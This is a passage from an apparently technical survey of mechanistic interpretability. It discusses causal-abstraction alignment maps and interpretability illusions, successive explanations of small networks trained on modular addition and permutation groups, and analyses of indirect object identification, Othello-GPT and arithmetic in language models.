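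DAS allows only rotations. That restriction matters a great deal, because the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be perfectly aligned with any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

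1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

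The adding network shows roughly why this works. Because the network keeps its inputs distinct, a complicated enough map can recover the whole input (1, 2, 3) from the activations. The map itself can then compute a + b or b + c, whichever the candidate calls for, so the network doesn't have to. After the swap, the map translates back into activations that make the network output 8 or 7, depending on the candidate. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

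The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the name task ("John gave the drink to"). The candidate had one variable, the order in which the names appeared. IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The researchers could also align the candidate with trained models too small to do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network succeeds at the task.

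They found something similar in a small network that decides whether two pairs of items are alike in the same way (both pairs match, or neither does). With random weights, IIA still exceeded 80%. With trained weights, rotations located the candidate's variables less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with the non-linear maps. Any conclusion drawn from it about where the network computes each comparison would therefore have depended partly on the choice of map.

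One candidate, which copied the first item, stayed at only about 50% with every map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it. In the name task, the maps failed on test sentences with names that were absent from training. Testing only on new sentences with the training names would therefore have missed the problem.

### What the linear restriction restores, and what it assumes

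A rotation is too simple to act as a lookup table that rewrites the answer for each input. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with linear maps rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end. With the most complex maps, it was nearly perfect throughout training. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore makes IIA depend much more on what the network has learned.

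Testing a candidate algorithm with a rotation assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace, meaning along one or more straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies with evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. A correct algorithm would get a low score if the network stored its variables in one of those ways.

Suppose that a layer stores two facts, A and B, each as +1 or −1, and that, according to a candidate algorithm, a single number in this layer records whether they match. No direction in the layer holds that number, but a non-linear map can produce it by multiplying A and B. The map can therefore get a perfect score even if the network doesn't compare A and B until several layers later. Another network might store the result of the comparison in this layer non-linearly, and then only a non-linear map would find it. The score alone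 doesn't show whether the network or the map made the comparison.

Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They find the linear results appealing, but admit they can't give a formal reason to trust them. They also found that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's accuracy, so even a rotation may itself learn part of the task.

Linearity also only limits how a candidate may be matched to the network. It does nothing to lengthen the list of candidates.

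### Can a linear swap still mislead?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activations along a direction may change the output as predicted, but do so by switching on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion.

A toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons. The first and third neurons hold x, and the second is always 0. The output is 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third, so the third neuron carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant.

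The base input x = 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and the source input x = 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Swapping in the source's value along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally changes the base's hidden state to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction stored x, although neither neuron affects the output in ordinary use.

Makelov and colleagues detect such cases by splitting a direction into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that affects their output. If swapping only the second part has a much smaller effect than swapping the whole direction, they count the direction as an illusion.

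Some of the researchers behind DAS objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied this check to the third neuron, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel out, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this check the right answer is an illusion. The supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, a smaller drop.

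Wu and colleagues seem to get one detail wrong in their reply. They note that the original code rescales each part to length one, and say that this would make the drop larger, but in this network it removes the drop. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so swapping that whole component gives 5, whichever direction we started from. Their conclusion still holds, because the rescaled check can't distinguish the two directions either.

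They argue more broadly that this is a fact about distributed representations rather than an illusion. Activations from real inputs generally vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so the overlap that the check detects will be common. They also describe the toy network as having several valid abstractions, and compare it to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways.

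The two sides mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what an explanation should describe. Someone who only wants to change the output can use either direction. But the mixed direction seems wrong to me as an account of how the network normally gets from input to output, because it relies on a neuron that is 0 on every input. Banning all swaps that create states no input produces wouldn't help, since swapping only the third neuron also creates one, (1, 0, 5). Researchers need to check separately which pathways both vary and affect the output on ordinary inputs.

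It is less clear how often this happens in real models. Makelov and colleagues reported illusions in GPT-2 on the name task, but IIA in the layers concerned was only 0% to 4.2%, although GPT-2 does the task with 91.6% accuracy. They relied instead on how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. Wu and colleagues read the low IIA as a failure to find any relevant structure, illusory or not. This criticism of the example is fair, but it doesn't rule out the problem in cases where IIA is high, like the toy network.

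### Attempts to widen the set of candidates

**Combining candidates.** Pîslar and colleagues stopped looking for one algorithm that fits every input because the adding network's middle layers were messy. A combined model might use a + b for some inputs, b + c for others, and only the total for the rest. Assigning every input to the total is perfectly faithful but gives no information about the intermediate steps, so they also measure an explanation's strength, the share of inputs that it assigns to something more specific than the total.

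Combinations of candidate algorithms covered more inputs than single candidates when the researchers required high faithfulness. On a second task, with true/false expressions, single candidates covered at most half of the inputs with perfect IIA, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a looser IIA threshold of 0.8, single candidates covered every input. Some of the gain may come from selection, because the procedure assigns inputs to candidates after testing which swaps succeed.

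This method assigns inputs to candidates automatically, and the resulting groups needn't follow any rule a person would recognise. But a person still writes every candidate, so if the network computes a + 2b and the candidates are a + b and b + c, no mixture of them will contain what the network computes.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts inputs by where a candidate algorithm works and uses the candidate's failures to improve it. The method links two inputs if swapping states between them works in both directions, then looks for large groups in which nearly all pairs are linked. It then tests whether a classifier can predict a new input's group, which guards against groups that exist only because of selection.

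Researchers trained GPT-2 small on a logic task of the form (p AND q) OR r, and began with a candidate algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. At one early position, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 0.78. They sorted the inputs and found two groups, one where "p AND q" was false and one where it was true. In the first group the answer is just r, so a position that holds only r looks as if it holds the answer. They therefore added "p AND q" as a variable. Repeating the process at an early, imperfect match for that variable separated out p. Starting with only the final answer as a variable, they had recovered the formula, and they concluded that the network didn't use the equivalent formula (p OR r) AND (q OR r).

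This does more than rank a fixed list, but the researchers still had to recognise what the groups had in common, and they had p, q and r available as labels. If the groups had differed in a property without a name, the researchers would still have learned from the sorting that the candidate was incomplete, but not which variable to add.

A result on a pretrained model suggests that this can matter. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements about who did what, then answered a question about one of them. Under the candidate algorithm, the model finds the answer by the statement's position. Sorting the inputs showed that this held mainly for the first three statements and the last. IIA on the inputs assigned to the candidate was 90% when Li and colleagues used position to select them and 98% when they used SAE features. Features of the model's activations therefore identified the inputs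 the candidate covered better than position, the obvious human description.

The method can also show that a subspace's name is too broad. In Llama-3.1-8B, a subspace that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3%. It worked about 98% of the time within groups dominated by English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, and very poorly for the rest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and a candidate to start from, and that they have tested it mainly on simple, single-variable candidates.

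In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to remove the need for a candidate algorithm. They observe that people can propose a method for two-digit addition because they have mastered it, but can't do the same for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Their method learns a small set of variables, which they call factors, directly from activations.

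Many sets of factors would fit the same activations, so the method needs assumptions to choose one. It mainly assumes that a few factors summarise how the neurons influence each other. Each factor must also have at least one neuron that feeds into only that factor, and at least one neuron that only that factor influences. Under these assumptions and some standard conditions, Saulus and colleagues prove that the pattern of connections between neurons and factors is unique, apart from the order of the factors. None of these assumptions involves human concepts. But the researcher has to supply the number of factors, and the theory assumes that this number is correct.

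In simulations where the true factors were known and some relationships were linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. In a small test on actual neural networks, Saulus and colleagues trained five networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, and set the number of factors to three. They compared the factors with concepts a person would use, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3. On a 0-to-1 scale that allows for curved relationships, the match averaged 0.72, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but the match for divisibility by 3 was much weaker.

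This search doesn't use human concepts, but the researchers score its results against a list of them. A factor that matches "divisible by 2" counts as a success. A factor that matches nothing on the list could be an error or part of a method that nobody listed, and Saulus and colleagues say they can't tell which. They propose changing the discovered factors to see whether the network's behaviour changes reliably, a test that wouldn't depend on matching factors to named concepts.

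## What did small networks trained on arithmetic and groups turn out to compute?

Several teams have explained the same kinds of small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks, so readers can see which parts of the first explanations lasted. These tasks have so few possible inputs that researchers can test a network on all of them. For two tasks, modular addition (where numbers wrap round to zero) and combining permutations, researchers published what looked like a complete algorithm built from textbook mathematics. Later teams trained similar networks, or downloaded the same ones, and came to different conclusions.

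### The Clock

Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs first, and only after around 10,000 passes through them did it get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. For the finished network, Nanda and colleagues proposed an algorithm that others later named the Clock:

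1. Each number n becomes a point on a circle at angle wn, with coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn). Here w is 360° × k/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The network combines the two points into a point at angle w(a + b). For the first coordinate, it uses the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and it uses a similar one for the sine.
3. Each candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

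For example, in 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. In coordinates, (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) combine to give (0.5, 0.87). The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer's neighbours would score above 0.998, so one circle hardly separates them from the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different frequencies, because a wrong answer that is next to the right one on one circle is probably not next to it on all of them.

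Nanda and colleagues found five such frequencies. The Clock formula with these five explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the test loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. They could also read cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) from the hidden neurons along fixed directions.

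This is good evidence that the hidden neurons carry the angle sum, but it doesn't show how they obtain it. The identity in step 2 requires multiplication, and a ReLU neuron doesn't multiply its inputs together.

### The Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, where the input determines how much information the network takes from each position. The other had constant attention, where the network always takes the same amount from each position and so adds the two numbers' embeddings. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and gave the right answers.

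For the network with constant attention, Zhong and colleagues proposed a different algorithm, called the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle and doubles the midpoint's angle. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is 0.87 from the centre at an angle of 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, so the answer is again 2.

| Sum (all equal 2 modulo 12) | Angles | Distance of midpoint from centre | Angle of midpoint | Doubled angle |
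|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 1 | 30° | 60° |
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 0.87 | 210° | 60° |
| 11 + 3 | 330°, 90° | 0.5 | 30° | 60° |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | 0 | none | none |

The midpoints for a given answer all lie on one line through the centre, some on one side of the centre and some on the other. Doubling the angle removes this difference, because 30° and 210° both become 60°.

The distances in the table follow from another textbook identity. The midpoint's coordinates are those of the point at angle w(a + b)/2, multiplied by cos(w(a − b)/2). The Pizza's score for a candidate c is therefore

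|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. This factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The sums 7 + 1, 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 have different answers, but all three midpoints are at the centre, so one Pizza circle can't tell them apart. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Other circles then have to make up for the weak signal.

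Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the two algorithms apart. They measured how much the right answer's score depends on a − b, on a scale where 0 means it depends on nothing else and 1 means a − b makes no difference. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle in the first network, its accuracy fell to 32.8% and was zero for some values of a − b. When they did the same to the second network, its accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

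With one circle isolated in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock's waves explain 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza scores, and that the reverse comparison also gives 81%. A researcher who tested only the Clock could therefore find a fairly good fit in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly, and misread it as partial support for the Clock.

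A further test used gradients, which measure how a score changes when one embedding moves slightly. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so moving either one has the same effect, whereas in the Clock the effects generally differ. The similarity of the two gradients was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because constant attention adds the embeddings before any non-linear step, which largely forces the gradients to match.

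Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks switched from Pizza-like to Clock-like measurements as attention got stronger, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. But these results cover only the networks that arranged numbers in near-perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. So Clock and Pizza, the two algorithms with everyday names, describe only the minority of networks that researchers could most easily recognise.

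### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Averaging two points is easy for a network, but doubling an angle is harder. Zhong and colleagues had checked the doubling step by running every input and looking at the outputs. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examined how the network performs this step internally.

They found that each hidden neuron has a preferred direction. It responds most strongly to midpoints in that direction, less to midpoints further from it, and not at all to those 90° or more away. The neuron's output weights follow a wave that peaks at twice the preferred angle. Six neurons with preferred directions 60° apart are enough to show the effect. For 8 + 6, the midpoint is at 210°, so only the neurons with preferred directions of 180° and 240° respond, and they respond equally. Doubling their angles gives 0° and 120°, the positions of 0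 and 4. Their two output waves add up to a wave that peaks halfway between those positions, at 2.

With more neurons, the sum approaches an integral, the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full turn. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to this area, and its phase (the angle by which its wave is shifted) fixes the rectangle's position. No neuron multiplies the two inputs, yet the total is the Clock's score. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the rectangles differed from the true integral by only 3% to 5%. They also trained networks from 150 other random starts. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires, and for 82% of the frequencies in these 100 networks the errors were below 10%.

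The closer look also exposed a puzzle. Yip and colleagues' main network had constant attention and should have been a Pizza, but the Clock formula fitted its complete scores better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza. The reason was a weaker second wave in most neurons, at double the main frequency. This wave contributes a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are opposite, w(a − b) is 180° and the Pizza signal vanishes, but the term supports the right answer. The term works slightly against the right answer when a and b are equal, which is where the Pizza signal is strongest. The total therefore depends much less on a − b and resembles a Clock. Zhong and colleagues had already seen circles at double the frequency, which they called accompanying pizzas, but concluded that they mattered little for the answer.

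### One algorithm or two?

The Clock and the Pizza may not be separate algorithms if a Pizza with a correction can produce Clock-like scores. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem splits a problem into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, a number's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 determine its remainder modulo 12. For example, 8 + 6 leaves remainder 2 modulo 3 and modulo 4. From 0 to 11, the numbers with remainder 2 modulo 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those with remainder 2 modulo 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. Mathematicians call such lists cosets.

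A prime modulus like 59 can't be split in this way, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Modulo 12 with k = 1, the numbers closest to 2 are 1 and 3. With k = 5, each step turns the wave by 150°, so the closest numbers are 7 and 9. A neuron centred on 2 responds most to 1, 2 and 3 if it uses the first frequency, and to 2, 7 and 9 if it uses the second, so again only 2 is on both lists.

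McCracken and colleagues started from the exact theorem. They expected networks to tend to learn frequencies that divide the modulus, and early results supported this. But the networks often learned only one such frequency alongside several that didn't divide the modulus, and the neurons behaved alike in both cases. So the researchers loosened the definition to cover both.

The looser definition makes the claim harder to refute, because any unbroken arc of a circle counts as an approximate coset, and a neuron whose input follows a single wave responds on one almost automatically. The more informative results are that first-layer neurons in all the architectures do follow such waves, and that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. One exception is networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use every available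 frequency (about half the modulus). McCracken and colleagues can't fully explain why.

Several of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. If attention in the Clock network added the angles, the inputs to its hidden neurons should form a circle, with one point for each sum. Instead they formed a filled disc, nearly identical to the Pizza network's, in which two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. The only different shape came from networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

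This result counts strongly against the idea that attention does the multiplication. It counts less against Nanda and colleagues' observation that the angle sum is present after the ReLU, because the disc describes the neurons' inputs before the ReLU. It also doesn't explain the difference in outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured (0.17 versus 0.85). *Grokking Can Be Steered* still uses this measure to classify networks, and all of its own networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990, at the Clock end. Yip and colleagues' second wave suggests one way that networks with similar hidden-layer inputs could produce such different outputs.

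### Permutations: matrices or cosets?

A permutation is a reordering, and applying two in sequence gives another permutation. The 120 permutations of five items form a group called S5, in which the order of the two inputs matters, unlike in addition. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to predict the combined permutation and proposed an algorithm that extends the Clock to any finite group.

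The algorithm relies on a representation, which assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix. For the right candidate this gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), so the trace can serve as the candidate's score. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds their angles. The trace is then 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's score.

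Chughtai and colleagues presented much the same kinds of evidence as there was for the Clock. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and replacing the scores with an approximation based on those two reduced the loss by 70%. The embeddings were concentrated on the same two representations, and they could extract the matrix product from the hidden neurons. Removing the relevant components destroyed performance.

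Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion after plotting individual neurons' values before the ReLU. The values fell into a few distinct clusters, and the permutations in each cluster formed a coset, here a set of permutations that share a property, such as putting item 5 in first place.

Their explanation of how a neuron detects this coset uses only addition. The first permutation moves item 5 to one of five places, and item 5 ends up first only if the second permutation moves whatever is in that place to the front. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from one permutation, depending on the place, and a number from the same list with its sign reversed from the other. The two numbers cancel when the places match, so the total is zero exactly when item 5 ends up first. Because the ReLU turns negative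 totals into zero, the network also needs neurons with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of item and place, identify every permutation.

Stander and colleagues went through the evidence for both explanations:

| Evidence | Matrix multiplication | Cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Scores correlate with the traces of a few representations | Predicted | Also expected, since counting shared cosets gives a similar pattern |
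| Weights are concentrated on those representations, and the network needs them | Predicted | Also expected |
| Embeddings hold the matrices, and the hidden layer multiplies them | Predicted | Not replicated, except for a one-number representation (odd or even) |
| Neuron inputs are nearly constant on cosets | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights (average correlation 81%) | Not predicted | Predicted |
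| Loss falls when the absolute value replaces the ReLU | Not predicted | Predicted |

The last row is the most striking. An absolute value is zero only when the two inputs cancel, so it can replace a pair of neurons with opposite signs. It is hard to see why that would help a network that multiplied matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the neurons correctly but incompletely. The group of permutations of four items gives the simplest example. Its matrices can be the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, each of which permutes the four corners. A neuron might measure how far one corner lies along a fixed direction after the move. Its value depends on the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also the same for every permutation that sends the corner to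 the same place, and these permutations form a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input has this corner structure exactly when it has both properties.

Their account also explains why networks learn one representation of S5 much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set of "corners" has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair, so the common representation needs 25 neurons and the rare one needs 100.

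Wu and colleagues noticed what was missing because they tried to turn each explanation into a short proof of the network's accuracy. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any of 100 networks trained on S5. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and for many of the others they could see where the network departed from it. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation can't be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. The success of the original interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset explanation, although a failure would have been strong evidence against it.

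### What drove the revisions

In both tasks, the first explanation was weakest at the hidden layer. Nanda and colleagues proposed that their network multiplied sines and cosines there, and Chughtai and colleagues proposed that theirs multiplied matrices. Both teams had good evidence of the layer's inputs and outputs, and they knew a textbook operation that would turn one into the other. Later teams found a less familiar method that used sums and ReLUs. It isn't clear that a preference for familiar mathematics made anyone stop early, since ReLU layers are hard to analyse anyway. But "multiplies" sounds like a complete description, so it is easy to overlook that the step hasn't been explained.

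The kind of test that had supported these descriptions seldom overturned them. Zhong and colleagues changed the architecture, Stander and colleagues looked at the values before the ReLU, and two other groups, Yip and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, asked for explanations that could be shown to hold without checking every input. More measurements of how well the Clock's waves fitted the scores would probably have kept confirming the Clock.

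Closer study sometimes made the explanations simpler. Two accounts of permutation networks became one, and the same may be happening with the Clock and the Pizza. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) builds on the tidier findings by describing how neurons with a single frequency combine into the full computation.

Earlier analyses of networks trained on modular multiplication found every frequency in use, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent complexity to the researchers' choice of waves, which suited addition. The paper relabels each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce that number. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 only requires adding their labels, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵ = 5. With waves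 that match these labels, the embeddings need few frequencies and the neurons form clean groups.

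## Do language models run the tidy algorithms first ascribed to them?

Researchers could check the Clock on every possible sum, but they can test an explanation of a language model on only a sample of prompts. Even so, they have proposed similarly tidy algorithms for choosing the right name in a sentence, tracking an Othello board and adding two numbers. Follow-up work on all three has shown which parts held up under further testing.

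### Choosing the right name

The name task from earlier sections ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to") became a standard test after Wang, Variengien and colleagues published a circuit for it in 2022. It is called indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object. They proposed that GPT-2 small finds the names, identifies which one occurs twice, and outputs the other. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" is repeated, and others use this to steer the final heads, called name movers, away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" into the answer. On its own, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's average gap in score between the right name and the wrong one.

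Ten of the 26 heads are not part of that three-step method. Eight are backup name movers, which normally do little, but start copying the right name when researchers remove the name movers. Because of them, removing the name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, and anyone who judged by ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. The other two are negative name movers, which attend to the right name and then lower its score. Wang and colleagues suggested that this might be a form of hedging, since a less confident model is penalized less when it is wrong.

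Results from earlier sections make this circuit look less special. Chen and colleagues found other circuits for the task, Mahale's circuits changed with the extraction method, and flexible alignment maps can match even untrained networks to a simple algorithm for the task. "Output the name that isn't repeated" still describes the model's behaviour well, but the claim that GPT-2 does this with these particular heads, in these steps, is much less secure.

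### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Although the model never receives a picture of the board, a linear probe can read the state of each square from its activations with high accuracy. If researchers edit the activations until the probe's reading changes, the model predicts moves that are legal on the edited board.

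How well the probes worked depended on how researchers labelled the discs. When researchers first used the labels black and white, in 2022, only non-linear probes worked well. Linear probes succeeded once others used "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Black and white are the obvious categories for someone looking at a board, but the network's own directions depend on whose turn it is.

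These results suggested that the model works out the board and then applies the rules of the game, but they didn't show how it does either. Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as a person would, because a board it finishes in layer 5 at one move isn't available to the earlier layers at the next move.

In 2024, an interim report proposed that the model combines many local rules instead. Under one rule, if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The researchers also looked for neurons that detect the 1,036 board patterns that can make a move legal. Neurons in three of the layers detected 75.2% of these patterns with scores above 0.99, on a 0-to-1 scale that penalises both misses and false alarms.

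The neurons were much better at detecting patterns than at promoting the matching moves. Removing pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percentage points on average, but removing those in the last layer raised it by 15. The researchers' best guess was that the model uses many independent heuristics (simple rules that are often but not always right), though they couldn't rule out that it also learns one short algorithm.

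A later bachelor's thesis project ran a harder test of a version of this idea. Its author wrote down rules for when discs change colour, found neurons that seemed to follow them, and then, for a given move, replaced every other neuron in a layer with its average activation. If the rules described what the layer did, the right discs should still have flipped. The result was no better than averaging all the neurons, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that few were replaced. The author had expected the test to succeed, and now considers the result mild evidence against the idea that neurons follow readable rules. The test covered only one family of rules, and the author warns that the code might contain a bug.

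### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, brought the Clock to full-size language models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models with six to eight billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so they described each number a by a straight line as well as circles:

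helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here T is the period, the distance after which a circle repeats, and C is a matrix that places these nine values in the model's activation space. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase. In 36 + 59, the angles add up as follows:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
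|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

On the circle with period 100, neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart, so a slightly noisy reading gives only "about 95". The circles with shorter periods determine the last digit, and the straight line distinguishes 95 from 195.

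The helix is a good description of how GPT-J represents numbers for addition. Replacing a number's activation with the fitted helix restored the right answer's score about 86% as well as the real activation did. Using the nine directions in which the activations vary most, a standard statistical summary of the same size, restored it 73% as well. This summary beat the helix on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so the helix leaves out something those tasks use.

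The evidence for the Clock is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the middle MLP layers (layers of neurons that process each position in the text separately) build a helix for a + b and that later ones read the answer from it. They take this helix as compelling evidence for the Clock, but if the model represents all numbers as helices, any method of getting from 36 and 59 to 95 could produce one. They suggest that the model combines the angles by multiplying sines and cosines, but they couldn't isolate this step, which Nanda and colleagues had also left open in their small network. They allow that the Clock might be one method among several, partly because the answer's helix had less influence in Llama.

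### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already reached a very different conclusion about the same kind of model in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They used patching to find the components that matter for prompts like "226 − 68 =", then looked at single neurons in the middle and late layers. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

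To see what such a neuron does, the researchers plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Many plots had recognisable shapes, from which the researchers listed five types of rule: a number lies in a range, leaves a certain remainder, or has certain digits; the two inputs are equal; or, for division only, the answer is one of a few specific results. A program then compared each neuron with each rule. For a rule that covers k prompts, it took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active, or contributed most to the right answer, and assigned the rule if these overlapped with the rule's prompts by at least 60%. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B.

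The paper's figure of 96% measures how well the whole circuit, with all its MLP layers and a few attention heads, preserves the right answer's score when everything else is set to its average. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it doesn't show how much accuracy these heuristics explain. The removal experiments are more relevant. Removing all the neurons with one label cut accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where the rule applies, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit a prompt brought accuracy close to zero. So the labelled neurons are necessary, and the labels help to identify which prompts need them. But these experiments don't show what share of the answers the rules would get right if the neurons followed them exactly.

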